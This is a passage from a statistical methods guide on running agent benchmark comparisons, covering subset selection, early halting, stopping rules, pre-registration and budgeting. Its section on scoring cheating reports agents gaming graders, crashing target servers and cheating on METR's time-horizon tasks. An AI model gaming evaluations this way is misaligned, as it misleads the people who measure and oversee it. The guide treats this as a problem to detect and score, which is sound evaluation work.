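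When there is little data from earlier evaluations, choosing tasks with item response theory can work worse than choosing them at random. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing 32 of 295 tasks from OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark. Each of nine agents was left out in turn, and its score on the full set was predicted from the chosen tasks.

| Selection method | Average error |
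|---|---|
| Energy distance | 4.42 points |
| Random within bands of difficulty | 5.08 |
| Uniform random | 5.95 |
| IRT-inspired | 8.08 |

The IRT-inspired method had only eight agents to learn from. The energy-distance method selects a subset whose pattern of past passes and failures resembles that of the full benchmark, then takes a plain average.

Aggarwal and colleagues chose 50 OSWorld tasks, which took 15% of the recorded running time. They report an error of 2.16 points for this subset, compared with 4.02 for random selection within bands of difficulty. However, the error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51, so the low figure at 50 is probably luck. The savings also depend on the benchmark. On OSWorld 2.0, 52 of the 63 tasks were needed to meet the same standard for rankings.

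When comparing two arms, a random subset of tasks is the safest choice. It gives unbiased estimates of each arm's score on the full task set and of the difference between the arms, though these are less precise than estimates from running every task. If the team filters tasks by difficulty instead, it should use earlier results to select them, not the episodes it will analyze. Otherwise it may keep tasks because one arm happened to do badly on them.

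### Predicting the outcome of an unfinished episode

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixed a bug with a one-line change at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps testing. An observer who knew the reference solution could have stopped the episode there, about halfway through. Other episodes look hopeless early, for example when an agent keeps making the same edit and getting the same error.

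EarlyEval learns to recognize such cases from recorded episodes of other agents on the same benchmark. It works as follows:

1. A program cuts each recorded episode after every step and labels each piece with the episode's final result.
2. It turns each piece into several hundred numbers. They describe the agent's behaviour (such as edits, errors and repeated actions), the text so far and, where available, the overlap with the reference solution.
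3. It trains two sets of decision trees, one to predict success and one to predict failure, and adjusts their outputs so that they approximate true probabilities.
4. When a new agent runs, the program calculates both probabilities after every step. If either reaches a threshold such as 95%, it halts the episode and records the predicted result.

The trees take less than a millisecond per step. A language model could make the same predictions, but running it would use up part of the saving.

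Shi and colleagues tested the method on more than 21,000 episodes from 16 agents on SWE-bench Verified, 37 on Terminal-Bench and 22 on Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks involving many software tools. They trained the predictors on data that excluded the agent under test. For Terminal-Bench, they also excluded every agent with the same model or, in a separate test, the same scaffold. The success predictor was unreliable outside SWE-bench, so the rows for the other benchmarks use only the failure predictor.

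| Benchmark | Steps saved | Average error in an agent's score | Rank correlation | Episodes halted as failures that would have passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26.0% | 1.1 points | 0.991 | 3.3% |
| Terminal-Bench, new model | 24.6% | 2.0 | 0.959 | 10.6% |
| Terminal-Bench, new scaffold | 12.7% | 0.9 | 0.994 | 8.2% |
| Toolathlon | 23.0% | 0.9 | 0.994 | 3.4% |

Across the benchmarks, 89% to 97% of the predictions were right. The method saves a larger share of tokens than of steps, because the last steps of an episode include the longest history. On SWE-bench Verified, it saved 33% of input tokens. Lowering the threshold there from 95% to 75% would save 63% of steps but raise the average error to 4.1 points.

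The predictors work less well on a new scaffold than on a new model. At the settings Shi and colleagues recommend for Terminal-Bench, the two predictors together saved 25.4% of steps for a new model and 17.7% for a new scaffold. The scaffold determines the order in which an agent reads, edits and tests, and the predictors rely mainly on that behaviour.

The last column of the table shows how often agents recovered late. On Terminal-Bench with a new model, the program halted 19 of every 100 episodes as failures, and about two of those would have passed. The resulting error varies between agents. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 4.6 points in the OpenHands scaffold, 3.6 in Terminus-2 and 1.2 in Claude Code. A comparison of OpenHands with Claude Code would therefore be wrong by 3.4 points, and adding tasks would not reduce that error. On Toolathlon, the three top-ranked agents lost 1.2 to 2.2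 points, while the average loss was 0.9. Strong agents probably recover from trouble more often, so early halting tends to shrink their lead.

The method is therefore least suitable for testing a change that helps agents recover. Suppose a new scaffold adds a final review that fixes a quarter of the episodes that would otherwise fail. If the program halts 20% of episodes before the review, the measured score will be 5 points too low, and the study may miss the improvement. Shi and colleagues did not test late recovery separately. They recommend early halting for routine development and full episodes for published scores.

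A random audit can remove the bias. Suppose the program would halt 200 of an arm's 1,000 episodes as failures, and the team lets a random 40 of these continue. If 4 of the 40 pass, the team estimates that 10% of the 200 would have passed and adds 2 percentage points to the arm's score. The audit gives up about a fifth of the saving, and the correction has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The team has to audit each arm separately, because the share of halted episodes that would have passed differs between arms.

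The savings from early halting and difficulty filtering probably overlap. Many episodes that look hopeless early are likely to be on tasks that nearly every agent fails, and the filter has already removed those tasks.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A team that watches results arrive will be tempted to stop when the difference looks significant. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% false positive rate only if the team tests once, after the last planned episode. Each extra look makes it more likely that the difference will exceed 1.96 standard errors by chance.

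The chance of a false alarm across five looks is lower than the 23% it would be if the looks were independent, because each look includes all the earlier data. For equally spaced looks at two equal arms, the chance of at least one significant result is as follows.

| Number of looks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 11% | 14% | 19% | 25% |

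With no limit on the number of looks, the difference is certain to cross 1.96 standard errors eventually.

Group-sequential designs, which come from clinical trials, fix the number of looks in advance and require more than 1.96 standard errors at some or all of them. The Pocock boundary uses the same threshold at every look, which is 2.41 standard errors for five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary starts much higher and falls close to the ordinary threshold, requiring 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04 standard errors for five looks. Both keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. If the looks aren't equally spaced, statistical software can calculate new thresholds from a schedule of how much of the 5% the team may use up by each point.

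### A worked stopping rule

The 200-task example in the section on cheap models ran each task four times in each arm, with σ² = 0.10 and τ² = 0.01. At $1.84 per episode, it cost $2,944 and had 82% power to detect a 5-point gain. To add a stopping rule, the team puts the tasks in random order, divides them into five batches of 40 and looks at the results after each batch.

| Tasks finished | Gap required by the ordinary test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Chance that O'Brien–Fleming has stopped, if the true gain is 5 points |
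|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.6 points | 9.3 | 17.7 | under 1% |
| 80 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 8% |
| 120 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 35% |
| 160 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 63% |
| 200 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 81% |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, the study uses about 158 tasks on average and costs about $2,300, while its power falls only from 82% to 81%. If the true gain were 10 points, the study would stop after about 94 tasks on average. If the arms were equal, it would nearly always run to the end, so the team also needs a rule for stopping early when a gain looks unlikely.

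Here is a complete rule for a team that wants to know whether to adopt arm B:

- After each batch, stop and adopt B if its lead reaches the O'Brien–Fleming threshold.
- After 120 tasks, stop and keep A if B is not ahead.
- Otherwise continue to 200 tasks, and adopt B only if its lead reaches the final threshold.

When the arms are equal, the giving-up rule cuts the average study to about 160 tasks. A team using it would abandon a true 5-point gain only about 1% of the time. The team has to write the rule down before the run, as the next section explains.

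This rule keeps the false-alarm rate correct, but stopping early exaggerates the measured gain. If the true gain is 5 points, studies that stop after 80 tasks will show a gain of about 10 points on average, because a study stops that early only when chance has inflated its result. A team that needs an accurate estimate can correct it for early stopping or run all the planned tasks.

For the new-task question, each batch should contain new tasks, as in this example. For the same-task question, each batch should run every task once, because stopping early would otherwise leave some tasks untested.

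### E-values and confidence sequences

Group-sequential thresholds assume a planned number of looks at the data. With an e-value, the team can look after every task and stop at any time. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the arms are equal.

One way to build an e-value is to bet on arm B. The team starts with a stake of 1, runs each arm once per task, and ignores tasks where both arms pass or both fail. It multiplies the stake by 1.4 when only B passes and by 0.6 when only A passes. If the arms are equal, these two outcomes are equally likely, so the stake stays the same on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks. Stopping and concluding that B is better when the stake reaches 20 is therefore a valid one-sided test at the 5% level.

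If B wins 20 of the disagreements and A wins 7, the stake is 1.4²⁰ × 0.6⁷ = 23.4, and the team can stop. The team may change the multipliers during the study, but each one must depend only on earlier results.

These two multipliers make the stake grow fastest for a team that expects B to win 70% of the disagreements. If B does win 70%, the stake reaches 20 after about 40 disagreements on average. If the arms disagree on a quarter of tasks, B is 10 points better and the study needs about 160 tasks on average. An ordinary one-sided test with 80% power would need about 150, so the e-value saves no tasks on average here. But it stops much sooner when the gain is larger than expected, and it lets the team add tasks later if the result is unclear.

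A confidence sequence does the same for intervals. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true difference at every look simultaneously, while an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one planned look. The sequence therefore has to be wider. A common type extends about 3.0 standard errors on each side at its narrowest, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval, so it needs about 2.4 times as many tasks to reach the same width.

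### Stopping at a target precision

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop software stops when the estimate is precise enough, whether or not one arm is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains the method. After each set of results, a Bayesian model calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default), given the model and the data. The software stops when the interval is narrower than a target, such as 5 points from end to end.

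The software applies this rule to single questions and to whole groups of questions. As a fallback, it also stops when the interval is barely narrowing. If the measured success rate is below 1%, it treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that it doesn't stop before a rare success appears. The method requires questions in random order, an option that the institute's evaluation framework offers but doesn't turn on by default.

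Pilditch tested it in nine settings, most with 200 questions and ten repeats each. The software ran every planned trial and recorded where it would have stopped. It would have skipped 57% to 97% of trials, and 81% on average. The scores from the shortened runs differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

These savings are unlikely to carry over to agents. The tests used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and writing tasks, and none involved a multi-turn agent. They also repeated each question ten times, which left many trials to cut. In the most extreme case, the software stopped after 54 of 2,000 trials, so it had used at most 54 of the 200 items.

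The intervals may also be wider than the stated 5 points. Pass/fail runs skipped at least 59% of trials, which leaves about 810 for the graduate-level science questions that GPT-4o answered correctly half the time. By the usual calculation, a 97% interval from 810 independent trials would be 7.6 points wide. The fallback, or early stopping on single questions, probably explains the difference. A team should report the interval it reached instead of the target.

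### Whether Bayesian analysis may ignore the stopping rule

Suppose an agent passes 9 of 12 episodes, and the team asks whether the agent's true success rate is above 50%. If the team planned 12 episodes, the one-sided p-value is 0.073. If it planned to continue until the third failure, the p-value is 0.033. The same episodes give different p-values because a p-value also depends on which other results could have occurred, and those differ between the two plans.

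A Bayesian analysis gives the same answer in both cases. It combines a prior, which is how plausible each success rate was beforehand, with the probability of the observed results. The stopping plan cancels out. Many Bayesians consider this a strength, since the team's private intentions are not evidence about the agent.

Critics reply that the false alarms remain. With a flat prior, which treats all differences between two arms as equally plausible, a 97.5% probability that B is better corresponds to a lead of 1.96 standard errors. A team that checks the results five times and stops when either arm has a 97.5% probability of being better will therefore declare a winner between two equal arms about 14% of the time, as it would with the ordinary test.

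Defenders answer that the problem is the prior. If true differences follow the prior, B will be better in at least 97.5% of the studies that stop with a 97.5% probability that it is, whatever the stopping rule. But a flat prior doesn't describe the effects of small changes to a prompt or scaffold. If such changes typically have true effects of about 2 points, a 7.6-point lead after the first 40 tasks gives an 82% probability that B is better, so the study continues.

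The two sides want different guarantees. The ordinary approach limits false alarms when the arms are equal, and it needs no prior. The Bayesian approach makes the stated probabilities correct on average over the effects the prior describes, but a poor prior can make them wrong. A company that knows how its past changes turned out has a reasonable prior for its own decisions. A team publishing a comparison should also simulate its Bayesian rule with equal arms and report the false-alarm rate, because the readers it has to persuade may not share its prior.

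Stopping at a target precision is less controversial because the rule doesn't depend on which arm is ahead. But for pass/fail outcomes, intervals are narrower near 0% and 100%, so a lucky or unlucky start can make the estimate look more precise than it is.

### Short episodes finish first

All of these rules assume that the results at each look are representative of later results. Agent episodes can break this assumption because passes and failures can take different lengths of time, as in the previous section.

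Suppose a team starts 40 tasks at once on each of two arms, and both arms pass half of them. Arm A takes 20 minutes whether it passes or fails. Arm B passes in 20 minutes, but its failures run until a 60-minute limit. After half an hour, A has passed 20 of its 40 finished tasks and B has passed all 20 of its finished tasks. B's apparent lead of 50 points would cross even the O'Brien–Fleming threshold for the first look, although the arms are equally good.

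Early results are biased upward when failures are slow and downward when failures are quick, as they often were for Nguyen's small model. Comparing only the tasks that both arms have finished doesn't remove the bias, because those are still the quick tasks.

The remedy is to define each batch before it starts and to look only when every episode in it has passed, failed or reached its limit. Episodes rerun after an infrastructure failure belong to their original batch, so the look must wait for them too. To keep the machines busy, the team can start the next batch while it waits, but it should leave the new episodes out of the current look. If the study then stops, the team will have paid for some episodes it didn't need. In the worked example, with 320 episodes per batch, it would waste about $59 if a tenth of the next batch were under way.

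## Fixing the plan before the confirmatory run

The false-alarm rate stays correct only if the team chose the stopping rule, the list of tasks, the number of repeats and the treatment of failed episodes before seeing results. Pre-registration means writing these decisions in a dated document before the run produces any outcomes. Researchers usually post the document on a public site such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, which records the date. A company can do the same privately if it stores the plan where nobody can alter it.

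Pre-registration overlaps with other safeguards but serves a different purpose. A held-out task set, which nobody used while designing the arms, stops the team from tuning an arm to the test, but the team can still pick a favourable analysis afterwards. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the data exist, so a null result gets published too. A replication repeats a finished study and costs as much as the original.

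A study can have one of these safeguards and lack another. Nguyen's test of the sub-agent change, for example, had a registered plan but reused tasks.

### What the plan has to cover

Small choices can decide the result of an experiment on language models. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and rule for outliers, the measured effect ran from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher who reported only one combination could have claimed a strong effect in either direction.

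An agent study has more choices than this, because it also has a scaffold, a sandbox and a bill.

| Item | What the team writes down | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Direction, smallest effect of interest, same tasks or new tasks | Switching to whichever outcome improved |
| Arms | Exact model version, provider, scaffold version, full prompts, settings and limits | Reporting the best of several set-ups |
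| Tasks | Every task's identifier, its source and any earlier use | Dropping tasks that went badly |
| Repeats | Number per task and the order of running | Giving a disappointing arm more tries |
| Exclusions | Conditions that a program can check without knowing the score | Removing inconvenient episodes |
| Infrastructure failures | Which errors count and how many reruns they allow | Rerunning ordinary failures |
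| Cheating | Definition, method of detection and score | Choosing the score after seeing who cheated |
| Analysis | The script, the test and the threshold | Trying tests until one is significant |
| Stopping rule | Number of looks and the threshold at each | Stopping on a lucky lead |
| Spending cap | Maximum cost and what happens when the study reaches it | Buying more data until the result changes |

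If the money runs out halfway through a batch, the team should analyse only the complete batches, because short episodes finish first and would be overrepresented in the partial one. The spending cap should also leave a margin above the forecast. If the standard deviation of an episode's cost is as large as its mean, a pilot with 160 episodes on 40 tasks estimates the average cost with a standard error of about 8% when cost varies only between runs of the same task, and 16% when it varies only between tasks. A cap 30% above the forecast would therefore seldom stop the study.

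Even a carefully written rule can be ambiguous. AI agents working separately re-implemented Nguyen's rule for accepting a change, and their results agreed with the original code on all 280 test datasets. After an amendment, they agreed on 193 of 194, but only once they had settled how to read the rule. A team should therefore run the analysis script on made-up data, then freeze it along with the written plan.

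Published guidance differs in how much of the table it covers. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template record the exact prompts, model versions, token limits, retry rules and the number of prompts tried during development. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes a protocol for AI evaluations of any kind, in which registration comes after setting goals, designing the evaluation and planning the project. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and does not mention pre-registration. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of governments, referred readers to the NIST draft and two other texts for agent-specific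 problems such as scaffold design and sandbox set-up.

### Episodes that fail for the wrong reason

Rerunning every failed episode once would raise a 50% score to 75%, as the section on repeats showed. The team therefore has to identify infrastructure failures without looking at whether the agent passed. It could, for example, allow one rerun when the log shows a lost connection to the model server. A crashed sandbox is harder to classify, because the agent may have crashed it by filling the disk. If the agent would do the same in real use, the episode should count as a failure.

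Such rules mattered three times in Nguyen's 4,620-episode experiment on prompt errors. The run stopped once because the system had too many files open, once because someone or something on the shared machine ended it, and once because the model server ran out of memory. After each stop, the program started the episodes that had never begun. It also reran the 24 interrupted episodes once each. Nguyen had also registered checks that scored the interrupted episodes as failures, and none of these checks produced a significant difference.

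Time limits had a larger effect. The arm that removed the model's earlier reasoning reached the five-minute limit without a solution in 11.5% of episodes, compared with 1.8% for the reference arm. It scored 2.1 points below the reference when those episodes counted as failures, and 1.3 points below when they were treated as missing in both arms. Another job shared the graphics card for most of the run, which may have caused some of the timeouts. Nguyen had registered both calculations, with the one that counts timeouts as failures as the main analysis. That is usually the right choice for a deployment decision, because a customer who gets no answer in time has not been helped.

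### How to score cheating

NIST defines cheating in an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. In its internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities, some agents crashed the target server with a denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting the vulnerability. NIST puts the rate of this kind of grader gaming at 4.8%.

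The score given to such episodes can determine the result. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

| Score for a cheating episode | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
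|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, so METR did not choose the 11.3-hour estimate from the three after seeing the results. But METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The fixed rule settled which one to report, but what the model could do without cheating remained uncertain. Discarding the episodes with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

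The rule for counting cheated passes can change which of two arms scores higher. Suppose each arm runs 1,000 episodes. Arm A passes 500 without cheating, while arm B passes 480 honestly and another 60 by cheating. Arm B leads by 4 percentage points if cheated passes count as passes, but trails by 2 if they count as failures.

| Score for a cheating episode | Arm A | Arm B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
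| Failure | 50.0% | 48.0% | −2.0 points |
| Discarded | 50.0% | 51.1% | +1.1 |
| Success | 50.0% | 54.0% | +4.0 |

A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because a faked fix is worth nothing to it. This rule can understate ability, since an agent that found a shortcut might have solved the task without it. A team that wants to measure ability could plan to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks in both arms, and should budget for the reruns. Whichever rule a team chooses, it can report the other two scores at no cost.

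The plan also needs a rule for detecting cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success. NIST built an AI tool that searches its stored transcripts for cheating. A team using such a tool should apply it to every episode in both arms, and reviewers of the flagged episodes should not know which arm each came from. If the team examines only the episodes of a surprising winner, it will find more cheating in that arm because it didn't check the other.

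### What happens when a team changes the rule afterwards

Nguyen simulated the pass rule from the section on screening before using it on real candidates. Besides a gain of at least 3.45 points and a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025, it has these conditions:

- At least three code repositories gain, and the average gain stays positive when any one repository is left out.
- The agent takes at most 1.2 times as long as the baseline, and infrastructure failures don't increase.
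- No repository loses the equivalent of two whole tasks or more.

The p-value comes from a wild cluster bootstrap, which treats repositories as the independent units. The program divides the average gain by its standard error. It then creates 9,999 artificial datasets with no true gain by randomly keeping or reversing the sign of each repository's results. The p-value is the share of those datasets whose ratio is at least as large as the ratio in the real data.

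The next table shows how often simulated candidates passed on Nguyen's two task sets, one with 72 tasks from 18 repositories and the other with 200 tasks from 20 repositories.

| Simulated candidate | 72 tasks | 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.23–1.90% | 0.00–0.50% |
| No average effect, but breaks a fifth of the repositories | 7.50% | 8.43% |
| No effect, worst tasks dropped after seeing the outcomes | 31.75% | 40.75% |
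| Even gain of 5.2 points | about 60% | about 90% |
| Gain confined to four repositories | 15.9% | 24.9% |

In 400 simulations for each set, dropping the worst tasks made a useless change pass about a third of the time on the small set and two fifths of the time on the large one. Both figures are accurate to within about 5 percentage points. The large set probably had more false passes because its standard error is smaller, which makes the same artificial gain look more significant.

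Removing a few tasks after the run can make a false positive much more likely. Suppose two equally good arms run once on 100 tasks and their results differ on 25 of them. If the team finds a reason to remove five tasks that only arm A passed, the chance of a significant result in favour of B rises from 2.5% to more than 20%. The reasons may sound good, since a team that looks hard at any failed task will often find something wrong with it. The team can avoid this bias by looking for faulty tasks before the run, or by applying the same inspection to tasks that only B passed.

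Suppose one in ten changes a team tests gives a uniform gain of 5.2 points and the rest do nothing. Under the frozen rule, about 78% of the changes that pass on the small set would be real improvements, as would about 95% of those that pass on the large set. If the team drops tasks afterwards, these shares fall to at most 26% on the small set and 21% on the large one, even if every real improvement passes.

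A rule frozen before the confirmatory run can still pass ineffective candidates too often. The candidate that breaks a fifth of the repositories has no average effect, yet it passes at three times the nominal 2.5% rate. Nguyen knew this only because the simulation included effects that differ between repositories.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

A dated plan does not prove that the team wrote it before running the experiment. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop a study on current models, register it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. This way, nobody can have tuned the study to that model's answers.

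They tested the idea on two classification tasks where the true effect was zero. In one, models judged whether peer reviews were AI-generated, but the reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, though neither day was lower on average. Each task had 100 items and 11 configurations that varied the prompt, the sampling settings or the number of items per request. A configuration counted as p-hacked, meaning tuned to give a false finding, if it moved the result at least 3 points in the desired direction. Across 20 models from four companies, the false finding failed to carry over to the next model in 17 of 23 cases in the review task and 32 of 44 in the diary task, or about 73% overall.

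Thomas and colleagues then followed their own protocol, registering the test on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of seven configurations that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six did not do so on Grok 4.20. With seven cases, the 95% interval for that share is about 49% to 97%.

The 73% should be compared with the base rate. In the diary task, configurations that had crossed the threshold on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time, compared with about 24% for all valid combinations of model and configuration. Choosing a successful configuration therefore gave a dishonest researcher almost no advantage in that task, which supports the protocol. But a false-finding rate of 27% is still high because the threshold was loose. A 3-point shift is well within chance for 100 items, and an ordinary one-sided test would have required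 9 points. In the review task, false findings carried over 26% of the time, compared with about 12% for all combinations, so some configurations did produce false findings on several models in a row.

Thomas and colleagues resampled the diary data to create differences of known size and found that the protocol didn't noticeably reduce the chance of detecting them. The average wait for the next eligible model would have been 14.5 days.

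Nobody appears to have tried this with multi-turn agents. It would suit a test of whether a scaffold helps frontier models in general. It can't help a company that must choose an arm built on today's model, because the result would be about the next model. The next model may also cost much more per episode. Thomas and colleagues suggest including the price per token in the eligibility rule, but an agent study also needs a dollar cap because models differ in how many tokens they use.

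### Does a fixed plan save money?

The argument that it does has four steps:

1. The team can make its design choices on cheap runs.
2. Each change of design after an expensive run means paying for another full run.
3. A fixed size and decision rule limit the number of expensive runs.
4. A result obtained this way needs fewer repeats before people believe it.

None of the studies in this section measures how much money registration saves. Carro and colleagues say registration makes researchers think through their methods before expensive data collection, but they give no figures. Nguyen counts every episode but has no similar project without registration for comparison. The argument that registration saves money therefore depends on whether each step in the reasoning is sound.

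A small model is good enough to find faults in graders, parsers and analysis scripts. It is a poor guide to token limits and scaffolds, as the section on cheap models showed, so some choices have to wait for a short run on the frontier model. Careful confirmation also can't fully make up for a bad choice of candidate. In *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), language models ran simulated laboratory searches with noisy measurements. One model often picked a winner after a single measurement. Replacing its last round with retests of its top candidates recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by picking the wrong one.

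The high price of episodes discourages new runs but doesn't prevent a team from reanalyzing old ones. The earlier example of 200 tasks and four repeats costs $2,944. Changing the prompt of one arm means rerunning 800 episodes for $1,472, or spending the full $2,944 again if the old baseline is no longer comparable. But the team can drop tasks, score cheating differently or try another test on its existing episodes for free, and the simulations show how much damage this can do.

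Vaccaro discusses the opposite objection, that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, and replies that low cost makes registration more necessary because a researcher can try many versions and report one. Registering a cheap experiment makes it more credible but can save almost no money.

**A limit on expensive runs.** Suppose a team without a fixed plan repeats the $2,944 study on new tasks after each disappointing result, for up to three runs in total, and adopts the change as soon as one run shows a significant gain.

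| | One run | Up to three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost if the change is useless | $2,944 | $8,600 |
| Chance of adopting a useless change | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Average cost if the true gain is 5 points | $2,944 | $3,570 |
| Chance of finding that gain | 82% | 99% |

Most of the runs saved are on useless changes, which would otherwise use all three runs. But the team also misses more real improvements. A team that wants 99% power can plan for it from the start, with a larger study or a sequential design that controls false alarms.

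The limit also applies to each hypothesis separately. Nguyen registered one confirmation for each of three candidates, and every additional confirmation gives a useless change another chance to pass. Dividing the 2.5% level by three would have required a p-value below 0.0083 for each candidate.

Registering the plan can reduce the number of tasks needed by making a stricter significance threshold unnecessary. It doesn't change σ² or τ², so it can't make a score more precise. If readers suspect that a result is the best of five analyses, they may ask for significance at the 1% level instead of 5%. Keeping 80% power at that level takes 49% more tasks, or about 300 instead of 200. Correcting for the best of 20 analyses takes 90% more. These corrections are too strict when the analyses are very similar, so they give an upper limit on the saving.

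Writing and testing the plan costs $480 if it takes eight hours at $60 an hour. For the $2,944 study, the plan saves money on average if it has more than a 16% chance of preventing one unnecessary repeat. For a $40 study, the only reason to register is to make the result more credible.

### When the plan is wrong

Fixing the plan can lock in a mistake, so the team should rehearse it first on a small scale. Running both arms once on ten spare tasks takes 20 episodes and costs about $37. This has an 88% chance of revealing a fault that affects one episode in ten, but only an 18% chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred. The rehearsal should cover every step through to the analysis script, and its episodes should not count towards the result.

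The team can look for rarer faults during the main run if it keeps the scores hidden, as in the blinded pilot described earlier. In Nguyen's prompt experiment, a program checked all 75,606 requests that got a reply and confirmed that every episode had used the prompts intended for its arm. The outcomes stayed sealed until a time set in advance.

If a check finds a fault, the team writes a dated amendment before it opens the results. It can correct a faulty grader and regrade every stored episode. If the sandbox was broken on ten tasks, the team should rerun those tasks in both arms, which costs about $147 with four repeats. After seeing the scores, the team can still correct a fault, but it should also report the results under the original plan. Vaccaro accepts documented changes of this kind, as do Carro and colleagues.

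An underpowered fixed plan can waste the whole budget. The team should calculate power before it registers the plan, and should postpone the run if the budget is too small to detect the smallest effect of interest. Vaccaro's template also allows staged registration, in which the team writes a rule beforehand for changing the design based on early data. In the 200-task example, the rule might be to run four repeats, or five if the pooled estimate of σ² is above 0.10.

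A null result from a large enough study is still useful. If the two arms in that example score the same, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 3.4, which rules out the 5-point gain the team was looking for. With 50 tasks and two repeats, the interval would extend about 9 points each way, too wide to rule out a 5-point gain.

Outsiders can't easily check that the plan came first. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, shows that the plan is unaltered. The hash proves the plan's date only if someone else recorded it at the time. Even then, the team might have run the experiment before writing the plan. Vaccaro asks researchers to declare how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, but a dishonest team could lie. Providers' invoices offer some independent evidence, because a thousand episodes run on a frontier model before the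 registration date would be hard to explain as a small pilot. Registering a plan for the next model gives the strongest proof, but the team has to wait for that model.

**Retired or changed models.** A provider may retire the registered model or change it without changing its name. The team can decide in advance either to switch to a named replacement or to end the study if the model is retired. It should also run the arms close together in time. If arm A runs one week and arm B the next, a model change in between can look like a difference between the arms. Nguyen ran all the arms back to back on each task and repeat, in a balanced order, so that a change in the server would affect them about equally.

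## A complete plan for a 5,000-dollar study

A team runs a coding agent on a frontier model and has six ideas for changing the agent's scaffold. It wants to know whether any of these changes would raise the success rate by at least 5 percentage points. It has 290 tasks with tests and reference solutions, and $5,000 for model calls. An episode costs about $2 with the frontier model and 5 cents with a small one.

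Running the baseline and all six changes four times on 200 tasks would take 5,600 episodes and cost $11,200. The following plan costs $3,750 and leaves $1,250 in reserve.

| Stage | Arms × tasks × repeats | Episodes | Cost | What the team may decide | What it may not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks without a model | all 290 tasks | 0 | $0 | Which tasks and prompts to repair or remove | Anything about success rates |
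| Small-model screen | 7 × 50 × 4 | 1,400 | $70 | Which changes are broken, and which two go on | How large a gain is, or that a change is useless on the frontier model |
| Frontier pilot | 3 × 40 × 2 | 240 | $480 | Which of the two to confirm, and how many repeats to run | Whether either change beats the baseline |
| Registered comparison | 2 × 200 × 4 | 1,600 | $3,200 | Whether the chosen change beats the baseline | Whether it is the best of the six |

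Before any model runs, a program randomly divides the tasks into sets of 50, 40 and 200, spreading each code repository's tasks across all three. No task appears in two stages, so a lucky result in the screen can't carry over into the final score.

### Checking the prices

The team can take typical token counts from *FlowPlan* (2026), a study of ways to make coding agents cheaper, which reports them for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, on 158 SWE-bench Pro tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an average episode read 3.63 million tokens from the cache, wrote 63,600 to it and produced 16,800 tokens of output. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, used less than a third as many tokens in total. The table applies current prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and from OpenAI to both sets of counts.

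| Model whose prices apply | Cost with Haiku 4.5's token counts | Cost with Sonnet 5's token counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.04 | $0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.38 | $0.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5.27 | $1.79 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.05 | $0.02 |

Both assumed prices are therefore plausible, although token use will vary by model. Runs cost about the same for a very different kind of agent. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports over $120,000 in model fees for more than 55,000 runs on robot tasks, or about $2.20 per run.

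Astra's input and output prices are only 25% above Fable's, but its price for cached tokens, which make up most of an agent's input, is five times as high. At $5.27 per episode, the plan would cost about $9,800, so the team would have to choose another model or design the study to detect a larger effect.

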